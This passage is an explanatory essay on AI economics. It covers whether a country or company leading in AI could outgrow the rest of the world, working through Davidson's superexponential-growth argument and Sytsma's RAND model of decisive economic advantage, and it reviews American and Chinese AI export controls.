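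Prices are more direct evidence. Mozilla reported in September 2026 that the best open-weight model scored three points below the proprietary leader and cost 60 percent as much. Many customers still chose to pay more, so a small lead in quality has some value. But open models limit what a company can charge for tasks they already do well. In the earlier example of a $10 AI system that replaces $1,000 of legal advice, the developer collects at most 1 percent of the value, which is less than Nordhaus's average for the first year.

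Developers may keep more of the value through complementary assets, including chips, loyal customers and access to those customers' data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies training on user feedback as an area where proprietary developers could dominate. Open-weight developers often cannot see how people use their models. This advantage could last even if every research idea leaked, since a rival would also need the users. The same newsletter predicts that open models will win a growing share of repetitive work, which doesn't require the best model.

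### Level gaps and growth gaps

With a diffusion lag of D years, the leader-follower delta at any time is

g(t) − g(t − D),

the leader's growth now minus its growth D years ago. If the leader's growth is constant, this is zero, and its only lasting advantage is a higher level of income. If the lag is close to zero as well and customers keep nearly all the value, even the difference in levels almost disappears.

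A fixed lag produces a lasting difference in growth only if the leader keeps accelerating. If the leader's growth rate rises by one percentage point every year, a country five years behind always grows five points more slowly, and the ratio of their incomes keeps rising. In the earlier example of hyperbolic growth, with a singularity in year 50, a follower with a five-year lag is about 11 percent poorer than the leader in year 10. By year 49, the leader is six times as rich as the follower and growing by 100 percent a year, compared with 17 percent for the follower.

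Without acceleration, the leader can keep growing faster only if something stops followers from getting the full benefit of its ideas. In Romer's model, complete isolation would be enough. If ideas get harder to find, isolation gives the leader an advantage only in its level of output, not in its growth rate, unless its research effort also keeps growing faster than everyone else's. Such sustained growth in research effort is easier to imagine with AI than with human researchers, since a country could keep adding chips long after it ran out of scientists. It would also have to keep others from learning about the resulting discoveries, through secrecy or by blocking access.

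## Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A country whose growth keeps accelerating can stay ahead even if other countries learn everything it knows a few years later. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers the extreme case, in which the leading country in AI eventually produces more than 99 percent of world output without attacking anyone. Such a country might have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014 called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to achieve "complete world domination".

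### The superexponential growth argument

The argument assumes AI that can do physical as well as cognitive work. Davidson expects the feedback loop between output and machine labour to make growth superexponential. If each country's growth rate also rises with the size of its own economy, the larger economy grows faster and the gap widens.

Davidson illustrates this with hyperbolic growth:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

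where Y₀ is a country's starting output and its growth rate at any moment is k times its current output. The next table sets k at 0.05 and the starting sizes at 1 and 0.5.

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio | Leader-follower delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 2 | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 3 | 6.7 points |
| 15 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 5 | 16 points |
| 19 | 20 | 0.95 | 21 | 95 points |

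If both countries grew exponentially at the same rate, the ratio would stay at 2. Here the smaller country follows the same path as the larger one, 20 years later.

Other superexponential paths also turn a fixed lag into a widening gap in output. If a leader's economy is 50 percent larger than a follower's and both grow by 3 percent a year, the leader is about 14 years ahead. If the follower stays 14 years behind while growth speeds up until output doubles every two years, the lag comes to span seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large.

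One country could therefore dominate only if growth became extremely fast. Replacing workers with machines would be enough only if something such as automated research kept raising the growth rate. The argument fails if weak links stop the acceleration early, and Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

### Trade and the 50 percent threshold

The assumption that growth depends on a country's own size is questionable because countries trade. If they trade extensively, growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If all other countries formed a bloc, it would produce the other 75 percent and outgrow the United States. By this reasoning, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

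Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly pass that threshold if it leads in AI. Between 1500 and 1900, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, from 1 to 8 percent. American output is now a third of everyone else's combined, and if that ratio rose eightfold, the United States would have 73 percent of the total. The same increase would give China 67 percent. Britain is a weak precedent, since its rise took four centuries and left it with less than a tenth of world output.

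A bloc could start above the threshold. By Forethought's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5 percent of world output, though the bloc would lose its majority if even Australia left.

A bare majority would also take a long time to become a large lead. Suppose the bloc starts at 50.5 percent, grows by 5 percent a year at first and follows the hyperbolic equation. After 19 years it is growing by 100 percent a year but is only 1.4 times as large as the rest of the world. To become five times as large, it has to grow by about 1,000 percent a year. Shortages of land, energy or materials might well stop the acceleration before then.

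Another objection is that no country can make everything it needs. The most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and an isolated United States would have to rediscover how to build them. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, so it could threaten to stop trading and demand better terms. It could also withdraw gradually and avoid an outright fall in output.

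Davidson argues that a fast-growing country might accept the loss because it would soon recover. But if growth depends on size, a country that loses two-thirds of its output also grows only a third as fast. An economy that had been doubling every year would take almost three years to regain its old size. If output had been doubling every week, recovery would take only a few weeks, as Davidson suggests.

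Members of a bloc might also worry that they would be left behind next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could overcome this fear, and a national government could stop part of its own country from breaking away.

### How fast technology would leak

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection, because followers can copy what the leader had to discover. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph of how performance rose with computing power, which made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train on a model's answers, or buy a robot and take it apart.

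To prevent this, a government would have to block many profitable sales by its own companies. That would make the country poorer in the short run but increase its share of future world output. Davidson thinks such an effort is most likely if a group of allies wants to outgrow authoritarian countries, or if a small group seizes power and uses obedient AI to run the government.

Davidson expects a lot of diffusion by default, because AI is more valuable in combination with factories, raw materials and manual workers, most of which are outside the United States. For example, American AI might direct German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots would build the next generation there too. If several AI companies competed for the work, German firms might keep most of the gains.

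The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disagrees because people leak, spy and reverse-engineer products at human speed. If AI makes the leader's technology advance 100 times as fast as normal, a rival that needs six months to copy a product falls behind by what would normally be 50 years of progress. Leaks would also become rarer once AI systems did all the sensitive research, since no human employee would know the secrets. On this view, a country with a lead of a few months might be able to outgrow everyone else.

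Davidson replies that followers would have AI too, and that AI good enough to speed up invention should also speed up copying. He and Kokotajlo therefore disagree largely about whether other countries would have comparable AI during the critical months. The best open-weight models are now only a few months behind the leading models, but Kokotajlo thinks a lead of a few months is enough. Davidson adds that software progress must eventually level off. If building robots and factories takes many years after that, followers have time to catch up.

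Even an enormous economic lead might not bring political control. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace points out that the American economy is 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson concedes that the original argument overlooked this, but expects a country that far ahead to eventually find a way to disable its rivals' weapons.

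### Space and single companies

A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns yet. One such resource is the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the earth. Suppose a country produces 90 percent of world output when space industry becomes practical, and claims 90 percent of the solar system's energy. Other countries might later match its technology, but they would still have only a tenth of the energy. It is less clear whether a country with 60 percent of output could claim much more than 60 percent of the energy. It would need an advantage from arriving first, and other countries would have good reason to stop it.

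Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital before a rival caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. If the company bought $1 trillion of machines nine months before a rival caught up, its stock of machines would have to double every month to pass that total, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that the stock would double once a year in the period just after AI matches human workers, which would leave the company with $1.7 trillion. Davidson later decided that more capable AI was the right starting point, which makes monthly doubling more plausible, but still considers the outcome unlikely. The company would also need the government not to intervene.

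### A model of decisive economic advantage

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models the contest between a leader and a follower in more detail. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when its initial lead widens by itself until the follower can do nothing to restore the balance. Unlike Davidson's argument, the model allows technology to spread, and Sytsma uses it to examine whether other feedbacks can outweigh that spread.

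The model tracks three gaps between the countries:

- x is the gap in technology, or how good each country's AI is.
- z is the gap in deployment, or how much each economy uses AI.
- h is the gap in hardware, such as chips and data centres.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the countries are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. With some symbols renamed, the equations are

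dx/dt = −c_x·x + a·z,

dz/dt = −c_z·z + b·x − τ·max(z − h, 0),

dh/dt = −c_h·h + i·y.

The c terms are closing rates, which measure how fast each gap would shrink by itself as the follower learns and invests. A closing rate of 0.14 a year halves a gap in about five years. The other terms are feedbacks:

- a is how much the leader's technology improves because it uses more AI, for example by collecting more data.
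- b is how much better technology leads to wider use.
- i is how much of an income gap, y, turns into extra hardware.
- τ slows deployment when the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run.

Each equation also has a head-start term, which favours the leader for 3 to 24 months and then fades. If investment responds quickly, the income gap is x + z.

In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and only the first two equations matter. To see whether the lead lasts, suppose both gaps grow at the same rate g. Then gx = −c_x·x + a·z and gz = −c_z·z + b·x. Rearranging and multiplying the two equations gives

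(g + c_x)(g + c_z) = ab.

If g is zero, the gaps stay constant and c_x·c_z equals ab. If ab is larger than that, g has to be positive and the gaps widen. The lead therefore disappears only if both gaps close on their own and

c_x·c_z > ab.

With both closing rates at 0.14, for example, their product is about 0.02. If a and b are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the gaps shrink by 4 percent a year. If a and b are both 0.2, their product is 0.04 and the gaps grow by 6 percent a year, even though technology spreads just as fast. Sytsma calls this feedback between use and improvement a development flywheel.

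When hardware is scarce, the leader learns only from the AI it can actually run, so h replaces z in the first equation and in the income gap. The lead then disappears if

c_x(c_h − i) > a·i.

If c_x is 0.14, c_h is 0.2 and a is 0.5, the lead grows when i is above about 0.044. In Sytsma's calibration, that is roughly equivalent to investing 4.4 percent of GDP a year in AI infrastructure. Hardware scarcity can therefore help a leading country stay ahead if it is rich enough to keep buying more hardware.

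### The simulations

Nobody has measured most of these parameters, so Sytsma drew values at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with 500 for each combination of four head starts and two speeds of investment. The benchmark for an extreme outcome is a 100-fold income gap. If incomes start equal, a gap that large requires a leader-follower delta of about 26 percentage points for 20 years.

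| Head start | Gap closes, fast investment | 100-fold gap, fast investment | Gap closes, slow investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 46% | 24% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 53% | 22% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 57% | 20% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 62% | 20% | 58% |

About half of all runs (2,024) reach a 100-fold gap. In another 28 percent, the lead reinforces itself but is still small after 20 years, when the leader is on average 30 percent richer. A longer head start makes extreme gaps more common but hardly changes how often the lead disappears.

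The head starts are also large. With two years of average draws and fast investment, the leader becomes about seven times as rich as the follower before any feedback begins.

Of the 2,024 extreme runs, 1,942 have self-improving technology, meaning a negative c_x. Another 80 come from reinvestment in hardware. Only two come from the development flywheel, because growing deployment soon runs into a shortage of hardware. The median time to a 100-fold gap is about 10 years with self-improving technology and 14.5 years without it, according to a summary also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*. The fastest runs take about three years.

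The headline result depends heavily on the range for c_x, which Sytsma draws evenly from −0.5 to 0.3. With that range, the technology gap is self-reinforcing from the start in 62.5 percent of runs, and in this model such a lead never disappears. Roughly 78 percent of those runs reach a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5.5 percent of the rest. One can therefore learn little from the simulations about how likely a decisive advantage is without already knowing how likely self-improving technology is.

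The lower limit of −0.5 is uncertain. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI researchers would make software progress four times as fast, then assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the extra speed remains as a gap between countries. If follower countries could copy more of the extra progress, self-improvement would be weaker.

### Linearity and perfect substitution

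The equations are linear, so the follower's catch-up rate grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the gap. In Nelson and Phelps's second model, the rate depends on the ratio of the leader's technology to the follower's. If the leader's technology is 100 times as good, the follower catches up more than 20 times as fast in their model. Sytsma acknowledges that if catch-up intensified as the gap grew, fewer leads would widen, and those that did would approach a large but finite limit.

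Without such a limit, the model soon gives absurd results. Suppose hardware is unlimited, both closing rates are 0.14, and a and b are both 0.5, the middle of their ranges. A leader that starts 10 percent richer, with equal gaps in technology and deployment, is 33 times as rich after 10 years and about 10^55 times as rich after 20. A linear model can show whether a small lead tends to grow, but its predictions for large gaps are unreliable.

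Sytsma also assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so neither can be a weak link that limits output. Suppose AI labour is ten times the human workforce in the leading country and equal to it in the follower. If the two kinds of labour simply add up, the leader has 5.5 times as much effective labour per person as the follower. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, the leader has only 1.8 times as much, and adding more AI in the leader could not raise this ratio above 2.

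According to an appendix, a decisive advantage is still possible when substitution is imperfect. But the appendix covers only elasticities above one, where additional AI keeps contributing strongly as AI becomes abundant. With an elasticity below one, that contribution fades, and the leader would need better technology or some other advantage to keep widening its lead.

### Early and late intervention

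Sytsma next tests what happens in the extreme runs if the follower tries to slow the leader once the leader is five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's technology, hardware and learning together. "Ecosystem containment" mainly limits how widely other countries use the leader's AI. The table shows how often each policy keeps the gap below 100-fold until year 20.

| Cause of the widening gap | Policy | Weak | Medium | Strong |
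|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improving technology | Denial | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Self-improving technology | Containment | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Other feedbacks | Denial | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Other feedbacks | Containment | 10% | 15% | 19% |

The last two rows rest on only about 80 runs, but the difference is large. It also makes sense, because restricting hardware can break a loop that runs through hardware but does little against technology that improves itself. In those runs, when strong denial fails to prevent the 100-fold gap, it delays it by an average of only 1.3 years.

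Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The simulations support the value of acting early for self-improving technology, where strong denial succeeds about 25 percent of the time if it starts soon enough, twice as often as when it starts at a fivefold gap. For the other feedbacks, force matters at least as much as timing. Strong denial works about equally well over a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it succeeds three times as often as weak denial.

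The benefit of acting early also depends on the 20-year cutoff. In a linear model, whether a gap eventually closes depends on the closing rates and feedbacks, not on the gap's current size (apart from the change when hardware runs short). A policy too weak to reverse the trend can still count as a success if it starts early enough to delay the 100-fold gap past year 20. In reality, a follower might lose the ability to impose such policies as it fell further behind, which would be a better reason to act early.

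### American chip controls

The simulated policies are ones a follower uses against a leader, whereas American restrictions on chip exports to China are used by the leader against a follower. In the model's terms, the restrictions lower c_h, the rate at which the hardware gap closes. With less hardware, the follower also uses less AI and learns less from it.

Halving c_h in the earlier example, from 0.2 to 0.1, would cut the investment needed for a self-reinforcing lead from 4.4 to 2.2 percent of GDP. The United States now spends about 2.5 percent of its GDP on data centres, so in this example the controls would turn a shrinking lead into a growing one. The example is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true values of a or the closing rates.

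American policy on chip exports has been mixed. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 chips and their equivalents. In May, the bureau confirmed that it still required licences based on where a buyer is headquartered, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports of advanced computing*.

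The controls still had a large gap. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could rent time on one in another country. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that a rule intended to stop this took effect on 19 November. Renting chips spreads the technology almost as well as buying them, so controls that cover only sales would do much less to preserve a lead than controls that also cover rentals.

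The controls seem to have had some effect. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says they have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, but that Chinese companies are finding workarounds. DeepSeek shows how better methods can make up for scarce chips when building a good model. Better methods help less when running that model throughout an economy, which is why Sytsma argues that convergence in AI capabilities need not bring convergence in income.

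### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, government or critical infrastructure. Other technologies would need a licence.

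The draft sets unusually specific thresholds for large models. According to the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*, a model's core technology counts as restricted if training took at least 10^26 operations, the model has at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or it ranks among the ten most capable in the world. The controls would cover selling the technology, licensing it abroad or transferring control of the company that owns it. Earlier in the year, the government blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that began in China and moved to Singapore.

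Most ways of using Chinese AI would still be allowed. The draft exempts access through apps, websites and programming interfaces, as well as anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers. *Nanfengchuang* gives the example of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks in the global top ten but would hardly be affected because anyone can already download it. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which has more than 2 trillion parameters, is not open and so would not get the exemption for public releases.

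The draft would therefore do little to slow the spread of models that Chinese companies have already released, or to stop rivals from learning from a model's answers. It would have a larger effect if companies stopped publishing their best models. Countries that rely on Chinese open-weight models to stay within a few months of the leaders would then have to buy access, use weaker models or develop their own. AsiaOne reports that Chinese officials had already talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones.
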